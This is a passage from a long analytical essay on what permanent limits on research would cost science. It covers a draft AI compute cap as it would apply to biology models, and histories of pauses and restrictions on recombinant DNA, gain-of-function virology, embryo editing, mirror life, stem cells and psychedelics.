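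The textbook discoveries are a partial check on the committees' preferences. When Krauss adds the textbook discoveries from the Nobel era, the share of discoveries that combine observation, experiment and a tested hypothesis hardly changes outside astronomy. But lists of great scientists also favour individuals over large teams, so adding these discoveries does little to correct the bias against big machines.

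### What large facilities add

Zhang and colleagues studied papers rather than prizes. They collected 310,086 papers from the websites of 88 large facilities, including particle accelerators and synchrotrons, which produce intense X-rays. To control for better scientists getting more time on the machines, they compared these with about three million other papers by the same last authors, who usually lead the research team. They counted a paper as novel if its references combined journals that other papers rarely cite together.

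With other factors held constant, a paper that used a facility had a 37.9 per cent chance of being novel, against 36.4 per cent for a paper by the same author that did not use one. The difference is statistically reliable but small. It was larger in fields that began to use such machines later. In health sciences, the chance was 62.3 per cent with a facility and 57.7 per cent without. In social sciences, it was 43.7 per cent with a facility and 30.1 per cent without, although that comparison covers only 26,000 papers and has a wide margin of error.

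The difference of one and a half percentage points is not a reliable estimate of how much science would lose without large facilities. Unusual references are a poor measure of what scientists discover with a facility. In 2015 the LIGO detectors picked up gravitational waves by measuring a change in distance of one ten-thousandth the width of a proton, and a paper on that result would be a landmark even if all its references were conventional. Researchers who did not use a facility for a particular paper could also build on what others had found there, which could make facilities look less useful than they are. On the other hand, facilities choose the proposals they expect to succeed, which could make them look more useful than they are. Zhang and colleagues ask what would happen to innovation without these facilities, but comparing papers from a world that has them cannot answer that.

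### More researchers for each advance

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb examined how much research it takes to keep up a given rate of progress. The number of components on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimated that research productivity across the American economy fell by half about every 13 years. At that rate, a country would need sixteen times as many researchers after 52 years to keep progress steady.

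Rescher's argument would predict this, although Bloom and his colleagues measured things such as chip density, crop yields and economic growth rather than scientific knowledge. Counting papers would not settle the matter. Clancy notes in *Science is getting harder* that scientists have strong incentives to publish, and if big discoveries become rarer they may write more papers about small ones.

Researchers' productivity fell over the period even though their tools improved enormously. It might have fallen much faster without the new tools, in which case a permanent limit would slow science even if the number of scientists kept growing. This can't be confirmed from the data, because no economy went without new tools for comparison. The figures also suggest a benefit of a narrow limit. If chip research employs 18 times as many people as it once did, stopping it would free many skilled people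 for other work.

### What a cap on computation would do to biology

The MIRI draft would require approval for AI training from 10^22 FLOP and ban it above 10^24. These thresholds target general-purpose AI, but they would also apply to the large models that biologists train. One of them is Evo 2, which a team led from the Arc Institute trained on DNA from all the branches of life and released in 2025. It can estimate whether a mutation is likely to be harmful and write new stretches of DNA.

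A common rule of thumb gives the computation in a training run as 6 × parameters × units of data. Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and the model uses about two operations per parameter to process each unit and four more to work out how to adjust itself. The larger version of Evo 2 has about 40 billion parameters and trained on roughly 9 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

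That is more than twice the cap. The largest version of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, took a reported 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which would exceed the cap by 7 per cent. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned two of its creators a share of the 2024 chemistry Nobel, needed far less. It trained for about eleven days on 64 of Google's TPU chips, which could have done at most about 7.5 × 10^21 operations in that time, even at their full theoretical speed.

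| Model | Training computation (FLOP) | Rule in the MIRI draft, without an exception |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Below 7.5 × 10^21 | No report or approval |
| Evo 2, smaller version (7 billion parameters) | About 1 × 10^23 | Approval and monitoring |
| ESM3, largest version | 1.07 × 10^24 | Ban |
| Evo 2, larger version | About 2.2 × 10^24 | Ban |

The cap would therefore have allowed the most celebrated scientific model and banned two later ones. The draft's separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training would let developers train the larger Evo 2 on about 420 billion more nucleotides, equivalent to roughly 140 human genomes. That is enough to adapt the model to a new task but far too little to build its successor.

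The draft's exceptions for medicine and drug discovery would make a large difference, because ESM3 and Evo 2 would both have a strong case for qualifying. The main burden on their developers might be waiting for permission and being inspected. Evo 2 might face a separate objection, because a model that writes DNA could help someone design a pathogen. Its developers excluded viruses that infect animals and plants from the training data for that reason.

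The exceptions would help less with general-purpose tools. Google DeepMind (2024) says that a significant share of scientists already use language models for everyday tasks such as coding and editing, but nobody could get an exception to make those models better at everything. Biologists have also borrowed heavily from general AI. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, was first used to translate languages, and its central technique later went into AlphaFold 2 and ESM3. Under the draft, biologists could still build the next protein model, but the research most likely to improve its design would be restricted.

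The same restriction would make the cap more limiting. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, as the draft cites, developers could match Evo 2 under the cap after about nine months. That rate comes from general AI and may not hold for DNA models, but either way the draft would halt much of the research that produces these improvements.

Exceptions to the limits also favour people who know what they are looking for. *Predictable serendipity* (2026) examines over 750 major discoveries and finds that about one in six reportedly involved a lucky accident, usually soon after somebody first used a new tool. Wilhelm Röntgen, for example, discovered X-rays using a discharge tube, and could not have applied for permission to look for them because he did not know they existed. A good licensing body could approve exploratory work without asking applicants to predict the results, but it would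 then find it harder to tell harmless exploration from the kind it was set up to prevent.

### How far science could go with what it has

Scientists could still discover a great deal without new instruments. Mathematicians and theorists could continue, as long as they had questions worth working on. Social scientists need new methods more than new machines, and a ban on hardware would still let them develop methods or borrow them from other fields. Krauss (2024), in *How nobel-prize breakthroughs in economics emerge and the field's influential empirical methods*, traces major advances in economics to econometrics in 1933, randomised trials in 1948 and new methods in game theory in 1950. Economists also took many of their best methods from fields such as public health.

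Scientists can also make discoveries in old data. In 2007 Duncan Lorimer and his colleagues found a powerful burst of radio waves, only a few thousandths of a second long, in recordings that an Australian telescope had made six years earlier. The discovery opened a new field of astronomy, but the recordings did not show which galaxy the burst had come from. To trace such bursts to their sources, astronomers needed telescopes that could pinpoint them as they happened.

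AlphaFold 2 is another case of both kinds. It learned from protein structures that biologists had worked out over decades and stored in a public archive, and Google DeepMind now offers 200 million predicted structures for free. Finding one structure by X-ray experiment can take years and cost about $100,000, by the company's estimate. Few people had suspected that the archive contained enough information to predict structures, and extracting it took new algorithms and faster chips.

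Existing instruments can still lead to new discoveries. According to *Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts*, scientists have not completely abandoned any of the major methods or instruments used across fields. The results from the 88 facilities also suggest that existing instruments have more to offer, since the extra novelty was greatest in fields where the machines were still unfamiliar. Krauss expects many breakthroughs from combining existing tools in new ways, such as using machine learning with chromatography, which separates the substances in a mixture. Such combinations would help under a narrow limit, but a broad limit might count each one as a new technology and forbid it.

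Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who argue against building superintelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), maintain that medicine can advance without it. The history of medicine supports this, because people found every cure so far without superintelligence. But the cap in the MIRI draft is far below superintelligence. Medicine could keep advancing under that cap but more slowly, in which case more patients would die before a treatment arrived.

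### Which sciences each kind of limit would slow

A narrow limit, such as a ban on laser enrichment of uranium or on certain experiments with pathogens, would spare nearly all of science, including astronomy. Most of the damage would be to fields close to the banned work and to research into defences.

The MIRI draft would do little direct harm to mathematics, archaeology or field biology. The harm to genomics and protein design would depend on the draft's exceptions. The restriction on better AI chips would affect more fields, because climate modellers, particle physicists and microscopists run much of their work on similar processors. They could buy more of the existing chips, but would need increasing amounts of money and electricity. The draft exempts AI safety tests, but researchers who could study only the permitted models would have to guess whether their methods would work on stronger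 ones. The draft makes the end of the halt depend on whether those methods would work.

A broad limit on new technology would first stop the fields that work at the edge of what their instruments can detect, such as particle physics and much of astronomy. Ecology, history and the social sciences could continue for a long time by using existing tools to study new questions. If Rescher is right, even these fields would eventually slow down, but no one has shown whether that would take decades or centuries.

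## Short research pauses in biology

Biologists have several times stopped work that they or their governments considered too dangerous. These pauses are direct evidence of how a limit affects the science around it, although the completed ones lasted only months or a few years. They also show who had to agree before the work could resume, and what persuaded them.

| Limit | Scope | Duration | Who could end it | What ended or extended it |
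|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause | Some experiments that join DNA from different species | July 1974 to February 1975 | The scientists observing it | Agreement on safety rules |
| H5N1 bird flu pause | Experiments that might help the virus spread between mammals | January 2012 to January 2013 | The virologists who declared it | Government reviews of safety rules |
| First US funding pause | Making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious | October 2014 to December 2017 | US government | A new review procedure |
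| Second US suspension, then ban | Making any disease agent more dangerous | Since May 2025, no end date | US government | A new policy in July 2026 made it a standing ban |
| Heritable genome editing | Pregnancies from embryos with edited DNA that later generations would inherit | Ten years, proposed in May 2025 | Each country's legislature | Still under debate |
| Mirror life | Living cells made of mirror-image molecules | No end date, proposed since December 2024 | Funders and governments | Still under debate |

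### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA and copy it inside bacteria. They mostly used *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut, and one planned experiment would have given it genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and a committee of colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments. According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, they also asked for a committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to draft safety rules, and for an international meeting. Berg's group had no evidence that the experiments were dangerous, but wanted time to find out whether they were.

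The meeting took place at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists attended to consider whether to lift the pause and on what terms. They decided, though not unanimously, that research should go ahead under strict guidelines.

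After a seven-month pause, the participants agreed on a way to resume the experiments, though nobody had shown that they were safe. Researchers would match the containment to the estimated risk, acknowledge that the first estimates were guesses, and revise them as evidence came in. Following this approach, the NIH guidelines of July 1976 set four levels of laboratory security and required weakened bacteria for riskier work. A few kinds of experiment remained banned, and others had to wait until late 1976, when NIH certified a strain of *E. coli* too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

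Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at NIH ran the best-known test of the danger. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, so even a small leak of infectious material would show up. In a maximum-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, they inserted the virus's complete DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy, and grew it in the weakened *E. coli*. They fed the living bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. None of the mice became infected. When the researchers cut the viral DNA back out of the plasmid and injected it, mice did become infected, which showed that the viral genes still worked and the test could detect them.

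In a companion experiment, the team put polyoma DNA into a virus that infects bacteria. When the particles carried two copies joined end to end, injecting them did infect mice, but they were many orders of magnitude less infectious than polyoma itself. Rowe and Martin found this reassuring because they considered the recombinant version safer than the natural one. Critics answered that bacteria and their viruses do not normally carry polyoma, so the experiment had demonstrated a new route of infection, however inefficient. The team had also tested only one animal virus in one laboratory species of bacterium.

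These results appeared in 1979, after NIH had already made its first major relaxation of the guidelines in December 1978, based on other evidence. By then, American laboratories had carried out more than 250 investigations with recombinant DNA, and specialists in gut infections had concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. Biologists had also discovered in 1977 that many animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, which made it less likely that a bacterium would produce an animal protein by accident. The polyoma results had more influence on the next revision, in January 1980, when NIH moved most work with the laboratory strain to the lowest level of containment. Rowe, who sat on the NIH advisory committee, had helped propose that change.

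Nearly all of this evidence came from research that the rules allowed. If the 1974 pause had continued, the 250 investigations would not have happened, and Rowe and Martin would have needed an exemption to do their experiment.

Related research hardly stopped. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, in the middle of the pause. Frederick Sanger in Cambridge, and Allan Maxam and Walter Gilbert at Harvard, published fast ways of reading DNA in 1977. Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, opened in 1976 and used bacteria to make human insulin in 1978. The insulin was approved for sale in 1982.

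The rules did give an advantage to one technique, and perhaps to one company. Genentech's scientists assembled their insulin genes chemically, and NIH regulated synthetic genes less strictly than genes copied from human tissue. Gilbert's group, which wanted to copy the human gene, had to fly to a British military laboratory at Porton Down to work under strict enough containment. But we can't tell from these episodes how much faster the field would have moved without the pause.

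The guidelines long outlasted the pause, and NIH still uses them. It revised them about every three months in the years after 1978. In August 2026, after nearly 50 years, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biological hazards and set lighter rules for low-risk work.

### Making pathogens more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe a new ability or strengthens an existing one. The controversial experiments make pathogens deadlier or more contagious, usually to find out which natural mutations to watch for. In 2011 two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Akst recounts in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* that the resulting outcry led to a year-long moratorium on such work.

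In January 2012, virologists announced a 60-day pause in some research on H5N1 bird flu. They ended it themselves a year later, after several governments had reviewed the safety rules for the work. No experiment had settled whether the research was too dangerous, and many of the people who judged that it could resume wanted to do it themselves.

The U.S. Government began the next pause in October 2014, after a series of accidents in federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for projects that might reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. (MERS is a coronavirus that had killed many of the people it infected in the Middle East.) The pause was to last until officials adopted a new policy. For work already under way, the government halted contracts but asked grant-holders to stop voluntarily.

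Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that 21 projects were paused. Ten later received exemptions, five for influenza and five for MERS, according to The Blaze (2017), which cited the New York Times. Seven of the ten came after only two months, when NIH released two influenza studies and five that used mice to study MERS, according to CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 18, 2014* (2014).

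The mouse studies show how a definition can cover more research than intended. Mice do not naturally get ill from MERS, so researchers had to adapt either the virus or the mouse before they could test a treatment. Discover's *NIH to Resume Funding Controversial 'Gain-of-Function' Research* explains the need to adapt the virus. Doing so makes it more harmful to a mammal, which was enough to trigger the pause. Yet GBH's *NIH Allows Restart of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014) reports that Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert who supported restrictions on the riskiest work, told NPR that no MERS or SARS scientists were trying to make those viruses more contagious in people. He thought it reasonable to release the coronavirus work from the pause.

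The other eleven projects fared worse. Ron Fouchier, whose Dutch laboratory had done one of the ferret experiments, told NPR that NIH had ordered him to stop work. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*, citing the journal Science, reports that when the pause ended in December 2017, NIH director Francis Collins called the eleven studies "probably obsolete" and expected anyone who wanted to resume to apply again. At least two of the affected projects kept their money. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office, records that officials redirected the funds within each award.

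Records show the number of projects and exemptions, but not how much the pause set back science. Collins's remark is an official's opinion and can be read in two ways. The studies may have become obsolete because other researchers had answered the same questions, in which case little was lost, or because the teams had moved on and nobody would now do the work.

This pause ended because of a new review procedure, again without a decisive experiment. The health department adopted a framework for reviewing proposals one by one, and NIH lifted the pause the same day, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*. Burki reported at the time that scientists were still split over whether the benefits justified the risks. According to Discover, a formal risk assessment that the government commissioned during the pause found that most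 projects would fall between the clearly necessary and the clearly too dangerous, so officials would still face hard choices.

### The American ban since 2025

The second American restriction began with an executive order on 5 May 2025. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the existing policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In June NIH (2025) announced that it would end funding for dangerous gain-of-function work in certain foreign countries and suspend the rest. The 120 days ran out in early September without a new policy, as Reason (2025) noted. The policy appeared in July 2026, more than ten months late, and the suspensions continued in the meantime.

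This order covered any disease agent and defined the research by its possible results, such as drug resistance, whereas the 2014 pause named particular viruses. In July 2025, the Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. NIH had flagged a further 172 for possible suspension. Tuberculosis researchers often breed resistant bacteria to learn how a drug works, which may be why the order affected so many of them. A group of scientific societies wrote in a letter, reproduced in the American Society for Microbiology's *ASM Leads Letter on Federal Biosecurity & Biosafety Policy*, that the suspensions were holding back treatments and diagnostic tests. The award count is evidence that the restriction spread well beyond pandemic viruses. The claim about treatments is a prediction by people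 whose grants were at stake, though they also know the work best.

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) makes the funding ban a permanent limit, although officials must review the policy at least every four years. Research counts as dangerous if it meets two conditions. It must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, among them:

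- making the agent more harmful, stable or contagious;
- making it resistant to vaccines or drugs, or harder to detect;
- changing which species or tissues it can infect;
- recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. If a project might produce one of these outcomes, a single national board must review it before any agency can fund it. The policy usually exempts purely computational research and allows the development of essential medical products. The ban does not cover private research for now, but an official working group will consider extending controls to it.

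The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review system. The policy allows them three to six months to do this. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives mid-November 2026 as the planned start.

The American Society for Microbiology objects that the categories are so broad that stopping the work would weaken the response to future outbreaks. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who supports the ban, disagrees. In *Headwinds and harm* (2026), he distinguishes research on dangerous natural viruses, which he considers a duty, from research that makes viruses more dangerous. He asks critics to name one case in which the second kind helped develop a diagnostic, drug or vaccine.

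Adapting the MERS virus to mice changes which species it can infect, so the work meets the first condition, and it has obvious uses in testing drugs. If the review board finds that mouse-adapted viruses pose no serious threat to society, the work can continue and Wain-Hobson's challenge remains hard to answer. Otherwise, the ban covers useful research. His challenge is also somewhat unfair to a small field that has spent several years under a pause, because researchers who run few experiments have few chances to find a benefit.

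Researchers have reason to avoid borderline work, because a scientist who fails to recognise and report dangerous research can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. Some will presumably drop projects that the board would have approved. Counts of suspended grants do not include this loss, because proposals that scientists never write go unrecorded.

### Heritable genome editing

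In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. The twins could pass the changes on to their own children. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) reports that he has since been released and has returned to gene-editing research without government support.

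Several leading scientists responded in 2019 by calling for a global moratorium rather than a permanent ban. BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* describes the proposal as an agreement among countries not to permit pregnancies from edited embryos unless certain conditions were met. Stem cell scientists disagreed over whether this was wise. The United States already had its own restriction. In December 2015, Congress added a clause to the annual budget that keeps the drug regulator from considering trials involving such embryos. The clause lasts only a year, but Congress has renewed it repeatedly.

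In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene-therapy researchers and companies asked for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable human genome editing, which they called far too risky and ethically fraught for use in patients (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025)). Their members work on treatments that patients do not pass on to their children, so they also have an interest in protecting their field from scandal. The call has no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out. The organisations repeated it in November 2025 after reports that companies wanted to normalise heritable editing (ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025)).

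The ten years may be a minimum. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, give three reasons for waiting "at least" that long: lack of medical need, unproven safety, and unresolved questions of ethics and governance. Experiments could answer only the safety question. People could disagree indefinitely about the other two, so a moratorium that waits for agreement could continue past any date its proposers had in mind.

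This proposal leaves room for learning because it covers pregnancies and not laboratory work. In June 2026 ISCT drew attention to a report that base editing, a method that changes single letters of DNA, had repaired some mutations in human embryos and created others. Such studies help establish whether the technique is safe enough to use, and they can continue throughout the moratorium where national law permits embryo research. They can't show how an edited child would fare over a lifetime, so that evidence would still be missing when the ten-year moratorium ended.

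### Mirror life

Many biological molecules are left- or right-handed, like gloves. Proteins in living things consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can make the opposite versions, which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, which would be a living cell composed entirely of these opposite versions.

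In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in Science that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without triggering an adequate defence. It might also spread in the environment, because the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria could not easily attack it. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* recalls that the group judged the ability to make one to be at least a decade away. Several members had once wanted to create mirror organisms themselves. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that they believe no researcher is now actively trying to.

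Official bodies have mostly accepted the warning. The World Health Organization stated in February 2026 that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm, according to ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026). The article also reports that a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on mirror cells, and that two foundations have refused to fund attempts to create mirror organisms. A month after the WHO statement, the United Nations' scientific advisory board found that the ability to build mirror life was growing, BBC Science Focus reports. The American policy of July 2026 goes furthest by classifying the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research and forbidding federal funding for it.

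The limit on mirror life comes closest of these to a permanent ban adopted before the technology exists. None of its supporters has proposed a date for lifting it. It also directly holds back very little research today, because apparently nobody is doing the work it rules out.

Restricting the steps that lead to a mirror organism would hold back more useful research than banning the organism itself. A mirror version of the ribosome, which cells use to make proteins, would let chemists produce mirror drugs much more cheaply, but it would also supply one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell. Work on ordinary synthetic cells is useful too, and it would teach people how to assemble a mirror one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, and says that regulating the enabling technologies needs more discussion. In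 *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) urge the United States to start work now on legislation and treaties, which take years, and to treat countermeasures as limited fallbacks.

Researchers could test recombinant DNA in stages, with each safe result supporting the next relaxation of the rules, but staged testing is much harder with mirror bacteria. Researchers can expose immune cells to harmless mirror molecules to learn whether the warning's main premise is right, but if the warning is right, making even one living mirror bacterium could be too dangerous. A later generation that wanted to lift the ban would therefore have to rely on immunology and ecology more than Rowe and Martin ever did.

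### From short pauses to permanent limits

Multiplying the modest damage from the completed pauses by fifty or a hundred years could give a figure that is far too low. The virologists of 2012 expected to be back at work in 60 days, and nobody closes a laboratory or retrains for another career over 60 days. People who expect a pause to end keep their samples frozen and their research plans ready. Once a pause seems permanent, students choose other subjects, and the loss in the thirtieth year includes everything those students would have done.

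The figure could also be too high. A sudden stop wastes half-finished experiments and the money spent on them, but only once. Over several decades, most scientists would find other questions worth studying, as happened on a small scale when officials redirected the grants in 2014. The short pauses don't show which error is larger.

The pauses also did not cover all research. The NIH guidelines did not bind private companies, and the 2014 funding pause applied only to US government money, so laboratories elsewhere could maintain the skills and publish results that helped everyone judge the risk. A guardian AI that enforced a limit worldwide would remove that source of evidence.

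A pause stays short only if somebody finds a reason to lift it. Short pauses are therefore a biased sample for judging permanent limits, because they exclude the bans that nobody lifted. Recombinant DNA had a danger that researchers could test in mice, thousands of biologists who wanted to use the method, and investors waiting for insulin. A ban on a technology with no easy way to test its dangers and no industry pressing to use it might have continued for decades.

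## Long restrictions on stem cells, embryos and psychedelic drugs

Scientists can wait out a short pause, but when a restriction has no end in sight, they have to find other funding, work with people abroad, use a different material or give up. Researchers have done all of these under three long restrictions. From 2001 to 2009, the United States limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. Since about 1970, drug laws have made LSD, psilocybin and similar drugs very hard to study. Since the 1980s, embryologists in most countries have agreed, or been required, not to grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days.

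### Stem cells: a limit on federal money

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any of the body's 200 or more cell types. James Thomson's laboratory in Wisconsin first isolated human ones in 1998, by a method that destroys the embryo. By then the federal government had not funded embryo research for two decades, partly by accident. Kheriaty recounts in *On Embryo-Destructive Research* that a 1970s regulation required an ethics board to review every such project. The board endorsed the research in principle in 1979, but its charter expired before it had approved any proposals, and nobody re-established it. With no board to review projects, the requirement blocked funding until Congress repealed it in 1993. In 1996 Congress barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos, and it has renewed the ban every year since.

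In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on existing stem cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory), but not for creating or studying new ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research*, the policy limited funding to 21 lines, and scientists worried about their quality. Most were contaminated with mouse cells. The limits didn't apply to money from states and private donors, but a scientist who used both federal and other money had to keep two separate laboratories.

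In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimated the policy's effect on American research. They counted the papers that cited 16 important pre-policy papers on human embryonic stem cells, reasoning that anyone who built on this work would almost have to cite it. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that also came out of American laboratories in 1998 but that no policy restricted. If American citations fell relative to foreign ones for stem cells but not for RNA interference, that would suggest the policy was the cause.

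Furman and his colleagues found that American output in 2001 was about half what the comparison predicted. It was 59 per cent below the prediction in 2002 and 2003 and 29 per cent below it from 2004 to 2007. In 2007 alone, the gap was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The policy was announced only in August 2001, so much of that year's drop probably came from uncertainty after the 2000 election, as they acknowledge.

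Rich universities adapted best. Research output from the top 25 American universities was on average about 33 per cent below the expected level, but it recovered almost completely after 2003. Output from other American institutions was 46 per cent below the expected level and recovered only in part. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell below the expected level only in 2001. State governments promised large sums, but the first state grants went out in December 2005, after the recovery had begun.

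*Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion article in The Scientist, argues that the limits increased funding by provoking states, companies and philanthropists into paying. Furman and his colleagues' figures support a weaker claim, that other money eventually made up for most of the loss. Their method follows only research that built on discoveries from before the policy, so it can't detect new lines of work that nobody started. It also compares Americans with foreigners, so it doesn't show how far the world's total output fell.

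### Whether reprogrammed cells were a way around the limit

In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka in Kyoto turned skin cells from mice into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells by adding four genes. A year later Yamanaka's group and Thomson's each did it with human cells. Making these induced pluripotent stem cells doesn't destroy embryos, and supporters of the Bush policy took them as proof that a limit can push science toward an acceptable alternative.

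This argument has some merit, since Yamanaka has said that he wanted to avoid using embryos. But the American funding policy did not bind a laboratory in Japan, and the discovery drew heavily on research with embryonic cells. Yamanaka started with 24 candidate genes, most of which he chose for their importance in embryonic stem cells. He grew the new cells under conditions developed for embryonic ones, and judged his success by how closely the new cells resembled them. Much of this knowledge came from research on mice, which nobody had restricted. The human version also drew on nearly a decade of work with human embryonic cells, some of it Thomson's own. In 2007 Thomson and Alan Leshner wrote that the breakthrough had come despite the restrictions.

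The case therefore shows that scientists can sometimes find a substitute for a forbidden material after studying the material itself. If every country had banned work on human embryonic cells in 1998, biologists could probably still have reprogrammed mouse cells, but they would have had much less to compare reprogrammed human cells with.

The same question came up again in January 2026, when NIH stopped funding research that uses human fetal tissue from abortions. Its director, Jay Bhattacharya, said the agency would also ask for comments on how to reduce or replace the use of embryonic stem cells, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration halts use of human fetal tissue in NIH-funded research*. Kheriaty, who opposes research that destroys embryos, told NIH that federal money should go to other kinds of stem cell, which he says have already led to treatments. As alternatives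 to fetal tissue, officials point to computer models and organoids, which are miniature organs grown from a patient's cells. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) replied that fetal tissue remains the gold standard for showing how human organs form, according to HealthDay's *NIH Ends Funding for Research Using Human Fetal Tissue* (2026). Spending on projects that use fetal tissue had already fallen from $115 million in 2018 to $53 million in 2024, so many researchers had evidently managed without it. But researchers still have to compare an organoid with real tissue to find out whether it is a good model.

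### Psychedelics: a shortage of evidence that renewed itself

Between the 1950s and the mid-1960s, psychiatrists published more than 1,000 clinical papers on LSD, covering about 40,000 patients. Governments then banned the drug, and a 1971 United Nations convention put LSD and psilocybin, the active substance in magic mushrooms, in Schedule I, its most restrictive category. MDMA, or ecstasy, followed in the 1980s. Clinical research with psychedelics nearly stopped for decades.

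No law forbade the research outright. Scientists could apply for a licence, but the conditions were so expensive that few did. Imperial College London's *Drug laws censor science* reports a 2013 appeal by the pharmacologist David Nutt and his co-authors to exempt research from the strictest controls. They described the obstacles of the time:

- Any British hospital could keep heroin, but only three had a licence for drugs in the strictest category. Getting one took about a year and cost thousands of pounds.
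- A supplier quoted Nutt at least £100,000 for 100 doses of psilocybin pure enough for a clinical trial.
- A Canadian team needed more than four years to get permission to import MDMA, after the health ministry had already approved its trial.
- In one American trial, two people had to weigh a few milligrams of psilocybin every day in case somebody had stolen some.

At £1,000 a dose, psilocybin for a trial giving 1,000 patients one dose each would cost £1 million. A company that expects to sell a medicine can pay that, but a university psychiatrist with a hunch usually cannot. Companies use the small early studies that such psychiatrists do to decide where to invest.

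Under American law, a drug belongs in Schedule I if it has a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use and no accepted safety under medical supervision. Researchers can show a medical use only by running trials, which Schedule I makes slow and expensive, and without trials the drug still meets the definition. This is worse than ordinary incomplete learning, because the missing evidence is itself a legal reason to keep the restriction. Nutt, in *Illegal drugs laws*, calls the UN conventions perhaps the greatest restriction on medical and life sciences research.

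Part of the gap has other causes. The early LSD papers were mostly case reports and uncontrolled studies. From 1962, American law required drug companies to prove in controlled trials that a medicine worked. The historian Matthew Oram argues that the difficulty of meeting this standard did as much to end LSD therapy as the controversy over recreational use. Sandoz, the Swiss company that made LSD, stopped supplying it in 1965, years before the UN convention. Companies also had little to gain from old drugs that were hard to patent and that patients would take only once or twice.

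Stigma seems to have mattered too. Pooling published results requires no licence, but apparently nobody did it for six randomised trials of LSD for alcoholism, all published by 1970, until Teri Krebs and Pål-Ørjan Johansen in 2012. They found that 59 per cent of the patients who took LSD had improved at the first follow-up, against 38 per cent of the others.

Ketamine gives a rough idea of how much the law delayed research on psychedelics. Like them, it is an old, cheap, mind-altering drug with recreational users, but doctors could use it freely because it was an approved anaesthetic. A small controlled trial in 2000 suggested that it relieved depression, and in 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a version of it for depression that had resisted other treatment. By late 2026, the FDA had not approved any psychedelic in Schedule I. But psychiatrists had been free to test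 ketamine since 1970 and took thirty years to run the 2000 trial, so a drug can be neglected for decades even when the law allows research on it.

### How psychedelic research restarted

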